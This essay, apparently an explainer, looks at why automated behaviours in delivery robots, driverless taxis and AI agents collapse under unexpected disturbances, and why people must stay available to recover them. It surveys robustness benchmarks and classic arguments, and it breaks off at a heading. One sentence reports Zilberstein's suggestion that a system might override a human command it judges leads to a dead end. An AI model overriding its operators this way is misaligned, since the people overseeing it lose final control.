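# Why automated behaviours break under unexpected disturbances, and why semi-autonomous systems need people to recover

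## Semi-autonomous systems and the case for human help

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or computer program that acts alone for stretches of time but needs a person's help in some situations. Examples include driverless taxis, Mars rovers, robot vacuum cleaners, software agents that handle office work, and the small wheeled robots that deliver meals along city pavements. The American company Serve Robotics had grown its fleet of delivery robots to more than 2,000 by the end of 2025, according to its annual report for that year (*Form 10-K*). Remote supervisors watch the robots over video links and help at road crossings or wherever a robot cannot find a way through. Less often, a member of staff goes out to a robot that is damaged or has too little charge to get home.

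This division of labour exists because a machine can do a routine job well thousands of times, then fail when something happens that nobody planned for. Engineers call this brittleness when performance collapses instead of getting a little worse. A person then has to fix the problem. Whether better machines will eventually remove the need for human help is several questions, and we need a few definitions to separate them.

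### The basic terms

A behaviour is a programmed or learned routine that turns what a system senses into actions towards a goal. Keeping to the middle of a pavement is a behaviour, and so is a software agent's routine for filling in a form. Each behaviour works as intended only within a range of conditions, called its operating envelope. The envelope for the pavement routine might include dry or wet ground but not deep snow, and gaps one metre wide but not half a metre.

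Vehicle makers write down such a range in advance and call it the operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines it as the conditions for which the maker designed the driving system, such as certain places, times of day or types of road. The declared domain states what the maker intends, but the real envelope can be smaller. For example, a maker may declare every pavement in a city and then discover that the sensors cannot detect clean glass.

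*Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, describes how a Serve robot went through the glass side of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026. The company's chief executive said that three sensors, each meant partly to catch the others' mistakes, had failed at the same moment. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, suspected that light and reflections were the cause. Winter dirt makes a pane easier to detect, but a rainstorm can wash it off.

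Rain on a bus shelter is therefore a disturbance, meaning an event or change that pushes a system towards or past the edge of its envelope. Most disturbances are mundane. In Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, Michael Sayre, whose company Cognicept Systems sold remote help for other firms' robots, lists blocked paths and lost position as the common ones. Others are more unusual. When a hotel robot that Cognicept supported began to send strange error codes, staff looked through its cameras and found that a drunk wedding guest had carried it to his room.

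Recovery means returning from a disturbed state to one from which the system can finish the task or end it safely. An intervention is any human input that changes what the system does, from a one-word answer to taking the controls. A safe stop is a state the system enters when it cannot continue, to keep risk low until help comes, but the system has not yet recovered. The European rules call the equivalent for vehicles a minimal risk condition, a stable standstill that makes a crash less likely.

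### What makes a system semi-autonomous

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, observed that researchers had no universally accepted definition of a semi-autonomous system and no standard definition of autonomy. Roughly, he wrote, people consider a system autonomous if it can make a plan to achieve its goals and carry it out without human help, even when something unexpected happens. That last requirement is hard to meet, and his own definition of a semi-autonomous system relaxes it. Such a system can operate autonomously under some conditions but may require human intervention to achieve its goals.

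A system is semi-autonomous if it needs human help to reach its goals, however much of the time it works alone. A robot that needs a person once a month still qualifies if the job would otherwise remain undone. In a later paper, *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato, Zilberstein and colleagues (2020) classed the "vast majority" of autonomous systems then under development as semi-autonomous.

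Zilberstein gives three reasons why a person might help a machine. The person may see or infer the state of things better than the machine does, as a driver often can. The person may be able to do something the machine cannot, such as climb stairs, which a robot vacuum cleaner can't do. Or the person may be better at something both can do, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it.

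He also sorts systems by what their planning software represents. In a type I system, the machine is the only actor in its model of the world. The Curiosity rover on Mars is an example. When it detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode and waits while engineers on Earth work out a new plan, but its own planning does not include those engineers. A type II system can include human actions in its plans. A vacuum cleaner of this type could text its owner asking to be moved to the second floor, then treat the move as a step with an uncertain delay.

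Before help arrives, a system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a dead end if it can't reach the goal even with help. A rover with a flat battery and no means of charging it is at a dead end. Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always keeps itself in a safe state, given a realistic model of how people respond, and weak otherwise. A realistic model has to allow for people who answer late or wrongly, so he suggests that a strong system might override a human command that leads to a dead end. Basich and colleagues instead assume that the person always has final authority.

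Semi-autonomous systems fall between fully automatic systems and remotely driven ones. A fully automatic system completes its task without help in every situation the task includes. A remotely driven machine does little by itself, because a person steers it from a distance the whole way. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported that the new model from Coco Robotics, another delivery company, would operate autonomously, whereas the company had previously relied on remote human drivers.

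Remote assistance falls between steering a machine and leaving it alone. A person gives advice from a distance, while the machine keeps control of its own movements. A takeover transfers direct control to the person. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the engineering body SAE International added separate terms for remote assistance and remote driving to its standard vocabulary of driving automation in 2021.

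Official labels do not always follow these distinctions. The 2022 text of the European rules for "fully automated" vehicles provides for a remote intervention operator. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes or, after a safe stop, ask it to move at no more than 6 km/h to a better spot, but must not drive it. A vehicle that relies on such an operator to complete some of its trips is semi-autonomous by Zilberstein's definition, even though the law classes it as fully automated.

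### In the loop and on the loop

People often use two phrases for the human role in overseeing machines. A system with a human in the loop cannot proceed until the person acts, while a system with a human on the loop proceeds by itself as the person watches and may step in. *Human In The Loop*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, draws much the same contrast, although in machine learning "in the loop" also covers people who label training data or review a model's output. Usage is loose elsewhere too. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a guide to military AI, takes the phrase to require human input at every stage of a decision, and adds that it does not appear in formal British or American doctrine.

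Basich and colleagues offer something more exact. They distinguish four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, a person performs the action by hand. Under verified autonomy, the machine must obtain approval before it acts. Under supervised autonomy, it acts while a person stands ready to override it, and under unsupervised autonomy nobody is involved. Verified autonomy is a human in the loop and supervised autonomy a human on the loop. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the machine moves from its present situation *s* to a new situation *s′* is:

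- verified: P(*s′*) = *a* · T(*s′*) + (1 − *a*) · [*s′* = *s*]
- supervised: P(*s′*) = (1 − *o*) · T(*s′*) + *o* · H(*s′*)

Here *a* is the chance that the person approves, and *o* is the chance that the person overrides. T(*s′*) is the probability that the machine's own action leads to *s′*, and H(*s′*) is the probability of reaching *s′* when the person takes control. The square bracket equals 1 if the situation stays as it was and 0 otherwise.

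If the supervisor is absent, a machine with a person in the loop receives no approval and stays where it is, which causes a delay. When the person is on the loop instead, *o* falls to zero and the second term of the formula disappears. This leaves exactly the formula for an unsupervised machine, so the supervisor's absence removes the protection that oversight provided.

### A robot and a branch

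A delivery robot carrying a hot meal might have 900 metres to go and need no human help for the first 600. One behaviour keeps it near the middle of the pavement, another slows it behind pedestrians, and a third steers it round a dustbin. A supervisor in an office is "on the loop", with the robot's camera picture on her screen alongside those of twenty other robots.

Last night's wind has brought down a branch, which lies across the pavement from a garden wall to the kerb. The robot's laser scanner picks up a ragged cloud of points ahead. The software classes the cloud as an obstacle, brakes a metre short of it and looks for a gap as wide as the robot plus a margin, but finds none. The robot could go round on the road, but the operator's rules forbid it. So it waits for thirty seconds, which works for most things that block a pavement, since people and dogs move on. The branch doesn't move,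 and the obstacle routine has no further steps. The robot then makes a safe stop. It backs up to the wall to leave room for people on foot, locks its brakes, flashes its lights and alerts the supervisor, who is involved from this point on.

She sees immediately that the obstacle is a branch, with its heavy end by the wall and only leaves and thin twigs near the kerb. She can give remote assistance by marking the twigs as safe to drive over and letting the robot do the rest, or by drawing it a path down a driveway, along the gutter for three metres and back up. If the robot follows the path badly, she can take over and steer it herself. If the branch is too thick everywhere, she can ring a nearby colleague to throw it over the wall. The incident illustrates all of Zilberstein's reasons for human help: she understands the scene better than the robot, she may steer better, and her colleague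 can move the branch by hand.

How long she takes also matters. The robot could sit safely by the wall all night, but the meal would be inedible within an hour or two. The robot would then have reached a dead end by Zilberstein's definition, even if it was undamaged.

If the branch is thinner and lies below the scanner's beam, the robot drives onto it, a fork in the wood lifts the chassis, and the wheels spin. Software that estimates position by counting wheel turns records steady progress down the street, although the robot is stuck. Because the robot detects no problem, it makes no safe stop and sends no alert. The supervisor is still on the loop, but she can help only if she happens to look at the right picture.

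### The argument in five premises

The case for keeping people available can now take the form of an argument:

1. Every automated behaviour works only within some operating envelope.
2. Disturbances outside that envelope keep occurring.
3. The system often cannot notice that this has happened, or cannot reason its way back.
4. A person often can.
5. Word of the trouble can reach that person in time, and the person is able to act.

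Therefore, whoever runs the system must keep a person available.

The claim that a person must help assumes that somebody wants the task finished or safely ended. A company could accept every premise of the argument and still choose to lose a delivery robot and the meal it carries rather than pay a supervisor. It would not have that choice if the vehicle were carrying a passenger.

The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If the third is false, the machine can look after itself and the person is an unnecessary expense. If the fifth is false, the machine needs help that the person cannot give, so the designers need another safeguard. The thin branch is an example of this second case, because the supervisor would know what to do but is never told about the problem.

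Premises 1 and 2 are matters of principle. As Woods (2018) explains in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, every system has finite resources and works in a changing environment, so every system has limits and meets events beyond them. Better engineering can extend those limits but cannot abolish them. The principle does not determine how often such events occur. A robot arm in a locked factory cell might go years without a serious surprise, while a robot on a pavement might meet one within hours. The principle also applies to people, so it does not favour them over machines. Premise 4 requires only that human limits often differ from those of machines.

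The last three premises are matters of fact, and the facts are changing. Starship's *Robots rolling around the community* (2022) reports that the company's delivery robots were over 99 percent autonomous and that one person oversaw tens of them, whereas the company had started with two or three people per robot. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a similar change in Seoul. After two years of commercial service, the delivery firm Baemin's robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without intervention. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original figure, and one operator supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three. At Serve, navigation software introduced in December 2026 cut interventions by a third.

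These are companies' figures about their own machines, and measuring help as a share of distance can make the need for it look small. On a one-kilometre trip, 0.8 percent is eight metres, about the width of a street, which is where a robot is most likely to need help. The trend still bears directly on premise 3, since fewer calls for help suggest that the machines are getting out of more trouble by themselves. Its effect on premise 5 is less clear, because each operator now has fewer calls per robot to answer but many more robots to watch. Premise 4 includes the word "often" because remote operators can also make mistakes. Two days after the Serve robot broke a bus shelter, a Coco robot hit another one in Chicago. According to the company, a remote operator had decided to steer it round a post and through the shelter, where the glass was hard to see in the dull light.

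## What brittleness is and how it is measured

A system is brittle if its performance collapses suddenly, rather than declining gradually, at the edge of its operating envelope, the range of conditions it can handle. For example, a brittle delivery robot might drive normally through four centimetres of snow but get stuck in five. A less brittle robot might slow down, wander a little and arrive late as the snow thickens.

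The systems engineer David Woods describes brittleness as "a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge system boundaries" in the lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*. A brittle system works well within its boundaries and gets much worse very quickly outside them. A robot that drops half its meals on a dry, empty pavement is unreliable rather than brittle, because it fails even in easy conditions.

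Woods draws on materials science, where brittleness has a similar meaning. A copper wire gives warning by bending before it breaks, while a glass rod looks the same under a growing load until it snaps. In Woods's account, the edge of the envelope may be sharp or blurred and may move over time. People easily become overconfident about where it lies, so systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. He calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch and keep working when events go past the planned limits.

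### Brittle programs in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, computer scientists applied the word "brittle" to expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge, usually as a list of rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called these programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

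His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors answered its questions about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria by typing single words or stock phrases. Each of its rules specified an action to carry out if a pattern matched the facts collected so far, and a series of these steps led to a recommended course of antibiotics. When doctors used it as intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

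McCarthy then considered a patient with the cholera bacterium in his intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended, because the program gave no advice on treating the diarrhoea. Its rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but did not represent illness or death.

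MYCIN failed more safely when a doctor entered a bacterium its builders had not known about, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease. The program displayed "unrecognized response", and a doctor who sees that message knows to look elsewhere. The cholera prescription, however, looks just like MYCIN's good advice. McCarthy's use of "brittle" covers both the poor performance and the missing warning, which can occur separately, whereas Woods's definition covers only the collapse in performance.

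McCarthy expected a doctor to catch the cholera mistake. In a 1983 draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, he wrote that until programs have some common sense, a person must judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. This is an early argument for human help, in which the person's job is to know the limits of what the program can handle.

In 1986 the computer scientist John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, proposed another way to avoid brittleness in a chapter called *Escaping Brittleness*. His programs also consisted of rules with a condition and an action, and many rules reacted at once to messages about the current situation. But these rules could change. One procedure strengthened the rules that had led to good results, and another built new rules from parts of old ones. Holland hoped that a program that kept learning would cope with situations its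 designers had never considered.

Most of today's robots and software agents do learn from data, though by other methods than Holland's, and they handle a far wider range of situations than MYCIN did. Any current chatbot, for example, can explain that a cholera patient needs fluids urgently. Woods, who has been raising the problem of brittleness since 1987, complains that people play it down because they believe the next advance in AI or control theory will remove it. Researchers can test whether learning has removed it.

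### Two robots that average 97 percent

An average success rate is a poor test of brittleness. Suppose 97 percent of a delivery company's jobs take place in routine conditions and 3 percent in unusual ones, such as deep snow. A steady robot that completes 97 percent of its jobs in both conditions has about the same average as a brittle robot that completes 99.9 percent of the routine jobs but only 3 percent of the unusual ones.

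| Per 1,000 jobs | Steady robot | Brittle robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 970 routine jobs | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| Failures in 30 unusual jobs | 0.9 | 29.1 |
| All failures | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| Overall success | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The overall success rate is the average of the success rates in each condition, weighted by each condition's share of the jobs. For the brittle robot this is 0.97 × 99.9 + 0.03 × 3, or 96.99 percent. This average doesn't show that nearly all of the brittle robot's failures happen in the snow.

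The average also holds only for that mix of conditions. In a snowy month when 30 percent of jobs are unusual, the steady robot still completes 97 percent of them and the brittle robot 71 percent. A short trial can also mislead, because twenty jobs picked at random from the original mix have a 54 percent chance of including no unusual ones. If there are none, the brittle robot will almost certainly look as good as the steady one, or better.

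The brittle robot may still be the better choice. If the company knows that snow is the problem, it can keep a person ready on snowy days and leave the robot alone on the others, whereas the steady robot could fail at any time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, for software agents, failures people can anticipate are better than rarer ones that nobody can predict. But the company has to know which conditions make the robot fail, and Woods's warning about overconfidence applies here.

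The steady robot is unreliable in the ordinary way, failing at a similar rate in all conditions, perhaps because a wheel motor sometimes cuts out. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of unreliability by running each task many times and scoring it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady robot scores 0.88 on average and the brittle robot 0.99. The brittle robot is more consistent because it fails in snow almost every time, so a company that tested only for consistency would find nothing wrong with it.

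Gradual degradation is also different from brittleness. A robot that slows a little with each centimetre of snow performs worse outside its operating envelope, but its supervisor can see the decline and act before the robot stops.

Weakness to deliberate attack can look very much like brittleness, and the same flaw may cause both. But unlike snow or fallen branches, an attacker searches for whatever does the most harm, so the system's worst case matters more than its average. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measures and count only natural variation and accidental faults.

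### Changing one thing at a time

To measure brittleness, a tester keeps the task the same, changes one condition and compares success rates before and after. The tester can report the percentage points lost or the share of success retained. Rabanser and colleagues use the share, dividing the success rate with the disturbance by the rate without it and capping the result at 1. The steady robot scores 1 for snow, and the brittle robot scores 0.03.

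A tester cannot tell from a single comparison whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. If a robot completes half its jobs in ten centimetres of snow, its performance may have fallen steadily as the snow deepened, or it may have dropped sharply at nine centimetres. The tester has to try several depths to find out.

Researchers have done much of this work on simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Many models complete more than 90 percent of them.

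*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models while varying seven conditions: camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1 percent of the original tasks. Changing the background lowered its success rate by less than five percentage points, but moving the camera reduced it to 59.7 percent, and changing the arm's starting position reduced it to 37.2 percent. Changing the arm's starting position also reduced another model, π0, from 94.2 percent to 6.6 percent.

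A small drop in a perturbation test doesn't always show that a model is robust. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only 15.6 points when its instructions were reworded, largely because the model was ignoring them. In one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction as with one. When the requested object was changed from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, because the arm tended to carry on with the original task.

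Fei and colleagues also tried to reduce these failures by retraining a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent when the starting position was changed.

Later methods have different gaps, and a method can greatly improve tolerance of one kind of disturbance while leaving a system weak against another. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that plans movements relative to what it observes rather than in fixed room coordinates. It reached 66.0 percent with a changed starting position, about twice the retrained model's figure, but only 69.7 percent with a moved camera. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) greatly reduced failures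 from visual changes, but failures from changes in wording and starting position remained.

### Cliffs and slopes

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied the strength of each disturbance. They tested seven models on 40 tasks under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, with five runs each, for a total of 93,800 attempts including the undisturbed runs. The models completed 79 to 97 percent of the undisturbed tasks but only 40 to 63 percent of the disturbed ones.

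Measuring brittleness by percentage points lost or by the share of success retained can change which model looks worse. The model UniVLA lost 39 points from a starting success rate of 79 percent, while AVA-VLA lost 45 points from 95 percent. AVA-VLA therefore lost more points, but UniVLA retained a smaller share of its original success.

The three strengths show roughly how each model fails. The table shows what share of their undisturbed success three of the models kept.

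| Disturbance | Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |
| Irrelevant extra instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | near 0% | near 0% |

As blur increased, the success of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fell steeply, whereas TBD-VLA lost about a third of its success at the mildest level and hardly any more after that. The extra instructions produced the result closest to Woods's sudden collapse. At the mildest level, which added a single irrelevant clause to the original instruction, OpenVLA-OFT failed almost every task, while five of the seven models retained 60 to 73 percent of their success. Every model got worse as the delay in commands grew.

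Three levels are too few to show exactly where performance drops sharply. One extra clause was enough to make OpenVLA-OFT collapse, but a drop between medium and strong blur could be sudden or gradual. The tests also used simulated arms, and Chen and colleagues list trials on real robots as future work.

### Faulty tools and changed screens

Software agents depend on tools, which are other programs they call to do things like look up a price or book a flight. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on nine language models 400 tasks, each in an undisturbed version and four disturbed ones. In two disturbed versions, a tool returned a visible error, such as a "not found" message. In the other two, it returned a normal-looking reply with wrong contents, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each kind of fault could be temporary or permanent.

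Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result without disturbances, completing 77 percent of the tasks. It completed 49 percent when a tool gave a temporary visible error and 27 percent when the error was permanent. It completed about 6 percent when the tool returned wrong contents, whether the fault was temporary or permanent. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found, in a separate test of seven models on 15,456 cases, that corrupted tool output was the main weakness.

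Zhu and colleagues then warned the agents that tools might fail and outlined how to respond. Sonnet's success after a temporary visible error rose to 75.5 percent, almost its undisturbed level, so a short instruction was enough to recover much of that loss. When the contents were wrong, success rose only to between 25 and 28 percent.

The comparison is imperfect because a permanent fault can make a task harder or even impossible. The researchers allowed for this by counting a sensible decision to stop as a success when no other route existed.

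Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten newer models on office work in banking, consulting and law. They disturbed the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant material or introducing errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest undisturbed score, 88.0, but also the largest drop, to 47.0 with the disturbances. GPT-5.6 Sol started slightly lower, at 85.5, and fell only to 80.6.

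The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain because there were only 25 office tasks, and each model attempted each task only once without disturbances. On a second set of tasks, in ordinary software applications, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 24 percent of its score and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 13 percent, a much smaller gap than on the office tasks. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models, the link between capability and robustness could be due to chance.

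Xu and colleagues also found that a small change can do more damage than a large one. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 points, whereas removing a tool lowered it by 5. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description still runs and produces no error message. Testers therefore can't rely on the size of an edit to control the strength of a disturbance.

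Some agents work by looking at a screen and clicking, as a person would. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these on 207 tasks with 42 kinds of everyday interference, such as pop-ups, slow loading and misleading labels. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in any of three attempts, yet interference still reduced every agent's success rate by between 14 and 79 percent of its original level. Two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each completed 40 percent of the undisturbed tasks. With interference, Mobile-Agent-E completed 26 percent and AppAgent 9 percent. Both used the same language model, GPT-5.5, so the difference probably comes from the software around it.

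AppAgent also became less safe, avoiding unsafe actions in every undisturbed run but in only 54 percent of disturbed runs. Counting completed tasks can therefore miss part of the harm.

Changes in timing generally did more damage than changes in appearance. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) reports a sharper version of this pattern for saved scripts, which carry out a task on a phone without calling a language model. When the researchers changed the font size, language or colour theme, scripts that had previously worked had average failure rates of 0, 0 and 10 percent for the three language models in the study. Interruptions such as a notification, a low-battery warning or a permission request raised those rates to between 83 and 100 percent. Testing the scripts only with new fonts and colours would therefore have made them look robust when they were brittle.

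### What the tester leaves out

In all of these studies, the tester chose the disturbances, and that choice affects the overall score. In *LIBERO-MOR*, for example, ten of the 22 disturbances involve the camera and only two involve the physical scene. Chen and colleagues gave each kind equal weight, but acknowledge that an operator with frequent communication delays might care about a different mix.

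No such weighting shows how often each disturbance will happen. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* states that its failure rates do not estimate how often a real user's phone would interrupt a script, so the researchers had to assume a frequency to work out the costs. In the snow example, a perturbation test would show that the brittle robot completes 3 percent of jobs in deep snow, but the company would still need a weather forecast to know how that would affect its deliveries.

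Most of the tests also change one thing at a time, while a winter storm brings snow, darkness and wet camera lenses together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each combination. A disturbance that leaves 80 percent of the original success rate and one that leaves 70 percent would together leave 56 percent if their effects were independent. Success rates under the pairs were consistently lower than expected from independent effects, so results for single disturbances make a system look safer than it is.

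Tests omit other disturbances because they are awkward to reproduce. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that tests of screen-using agents rely on artificial or temporary changes, while real users' screens differ permanently because each person has a different history and different records in the same app. Testers also tend to keep the task possible. Xu and colleagues rejected any altered task that no longer had a solution, which makes the comparison fair but excludes cases where the right response is to give up and call someone.

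Retraining also makes brittleness harder to measure. When Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT, they generated the new scenes with the same automated methods that had produced their tests. The improvement with moved cameras is real and useful, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a disturbance it hadn't been trained on.

In slides on the website of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, Woods (2022) calls a system "robust" if it can handle well-modelled disruptions, and treats being prepared for surprise as a separate ability. Every disturbance in a benchmark is well modelled, because somebody had to program it. A low score is therefore good evidence that a system is brittle, but a high score shows only that it can handle the disturbances on the list. Woods argues that events at the limits of what a system can handle are ones the model does not account for, rather than rare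 cases within it, so running the same tests more often will not find them.

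## Why preparation does not cover every disturbance

A designer can add a missing disturbance to a benchmark's list, retrain the system and test again. But if premises 1 and 2 are right, the list will never be complete, because every behaviour has a limited operating envelope and disturbances outside it keep occurring. Four older arguments support those premises. Each relies on an assumption that is true of only some machines, and the record of driverless taxis in 2026 provides a way to test the arguments.

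### Conditions that nobody can list

John McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the difficulty of stating every condition on which an action's success depends. In his example from *Circumscription* (1980), crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of conditions grows, anyone can think of another.

A delivery robot might use the rule that driving forward brings it closer to the customer if the pavement ahead is clear and the battery is charged. The rule is false on ice or wet cement, or when someone picks the robot up. Adding these exceptions makes the rule more accurate but harder to use, because the robot would have to check for every one of them before it moved.

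McCarthy's remedy was to let the program jump to conclusions. The rule gets one extra condition, that nothing is abnormal:

clear path ∧ charged battery ∧ ¬abnormal → driving forward works

The program then assumes that as few things are abnormal as its facts allow, and withdraws the conclusion if it receives information about the ice. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. It makes the rule usable without a complete list, but a robot with no information about ice still drives forward and slides.

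The argument assumes an open environment, such as a pavement, where disturbances can take indefinitely many forms. This assumption fails for a chessboard, where the rules fix everything that can happen, and barely holds in a locked factory cell.

The best objection is that an endless list may not matter. Most of the conditions people can add are so improbable that a company could ignore them all and lose one delivery in a million. McCarthy's argument supports premise 1 by giving a reason to think no list is complete. Premise 2 also depends on how often the missing conditions occur.

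### Estimating what the log has missed

A company can estimate that frequency from its own records. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. Suppose a delivery company has logged 10,000 disturbances and sorted them by kind, and 400 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next disturbance will be of a kind never seen is:

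P(new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N* = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

Here *N* is the number of logged disturbances and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If we remove one of the 10,000 entries at random, there is a 4 percent chance that it is one of the 400 whose kind appears nowhere else in the log. The next disturbance relates to the whole log much as the removed entry relates to the other 9,999, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about 4 percent.

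About 4 percent of future disturbances will therefore be of a kind not seen before. A fleet that meets 1,000 disturbances a day should meet about 40 of these on the first day. The daily number falls as the log fills up, but slowly if there are very many rare kinds.

The estimate assumes that future disturbances will come from the same mixture as the logged ones. A company breaks that assumption when it moves into a city with trams or sends its robots out at night for the first time. The sampling error in this example is only a few tenths of a percentage point, so such a change could easily cause a larger error.

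The number of disturbances that count as new also depends on how the company groups them. Nearly all are new if it records every fallen branch as a separate kind, but almost none are if it groups branches, bins and snowdrifts as "blocked path". Even a new kind of disturbance may not cause a failure. For example, a robot that waits for dogs to move on will probably get past a goat the first time it meets one. For planning, it is therefore most useful to sort disturbances by the response they need.

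### Enough responses to go round

A controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances demand. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), called this the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of distinguishable possibilities.

The proof is short. Suppose a robot can meet *D* disturbances and has *R* responses, and that any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Whatever rule the robot follows, it has to share *D* disturbances among *R* responses, so at least one response must serve *D*/*R* of them or more. Those disturbances all end differently, and therefore:

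number of different outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*

With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes are possible. If only one is acceptable, such as a hot meal at the right door, the robot needs 12 responses.

In May 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reported a fault of this sort to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The software detected the water but lacked the right response, since slowing down suits many hazards but not deep water.

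Ashby's weakest assumption is that every disturbance needs its own response. Braking works for a dog, a pram or a dustbin, and a designer can also program the software to stop safely for anything it does not recognise. If stopping were acceptable everywhere, that one extra response would cover an unlimited number of disturbances.

Stopping is nearly harmless for a delivery robot beside a garden wall, at least for an hour or so. It is much less so for a taxi in a moving lane of traffic, or for thirty taxis that all stop in the same street. Stopping also leaves the job unfinished, and finishing it requires the response the machine lacked in the first place.

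### Robust yet fragile

Ashby's law concerns how many responses a system has. Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control engineer, asked what happens when a designer has to choose which disturbances to prepare for. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) uses a model forest on a grid. Sparks fall more often in some places, and a planner can leave squares empty as firebreaks. To save the most timber on average, the planner divides the forest into small plots where sparks are common and large plots where they are rare.

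Ordinary fires then do little damage, but a spark in one of the large plots burns a lot of forest. If the pattern of sparks shifts, the firebreaks are in the wrong places. Carlson and Doyle described such systems as "robust, yet fragile" because they withstand the disturbances their designers expected but are unusually vulnerable to other disturbances and to design mistakes.

A small calculation shows the same effect in a delivery robot. Suppose its makers have 40 weeks to prepare for two disturbances, blocked paths and lost position, and *w* weeks of work on either disturbance cuts the resulting delay to 600/*w* minutes. They expect 90 percent of disturbances to be blocked paths. The average delay is lowest when they divide the weeks in proportion to the square roots of the two probabilities, spending three times as long on blocked paths as on lost position.

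| | Tuned plan (30 and 10 weeks) | Even plan (20 and 20 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from a blocked path | 20 min | 30 min |
| Delay from lost position | 60 min | 30 min |
| Average if 90% are blocked paths | 24 min | 30 min |
| Average if 90% are lost positions | 56 min | 30 min |

The tuned plan saves six minutes per disturbance if the forecast holds, but adds 26 minutes if the proportions reverse. It allots no weeks of preparation to a disturbance missing from the forecast.

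This argument assumes that the budget is fixed and that the designer cares only about the average outcome. Either assumption may fail. A better camera might help with both blocked paths and lost position, in which case there is no trade-off. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and J. Doyne Farmer showed in *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002) that the biggest fires become far less likely if the forest planner is averse to large losses, rather than concerned only with the average. So some of the fragility comes from what the designer chose to optimise. But the cautious planner still works from a known map of sparks, so the plan protects against rare fires but not against a beetle that eats the trees.

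### Doyle's catch

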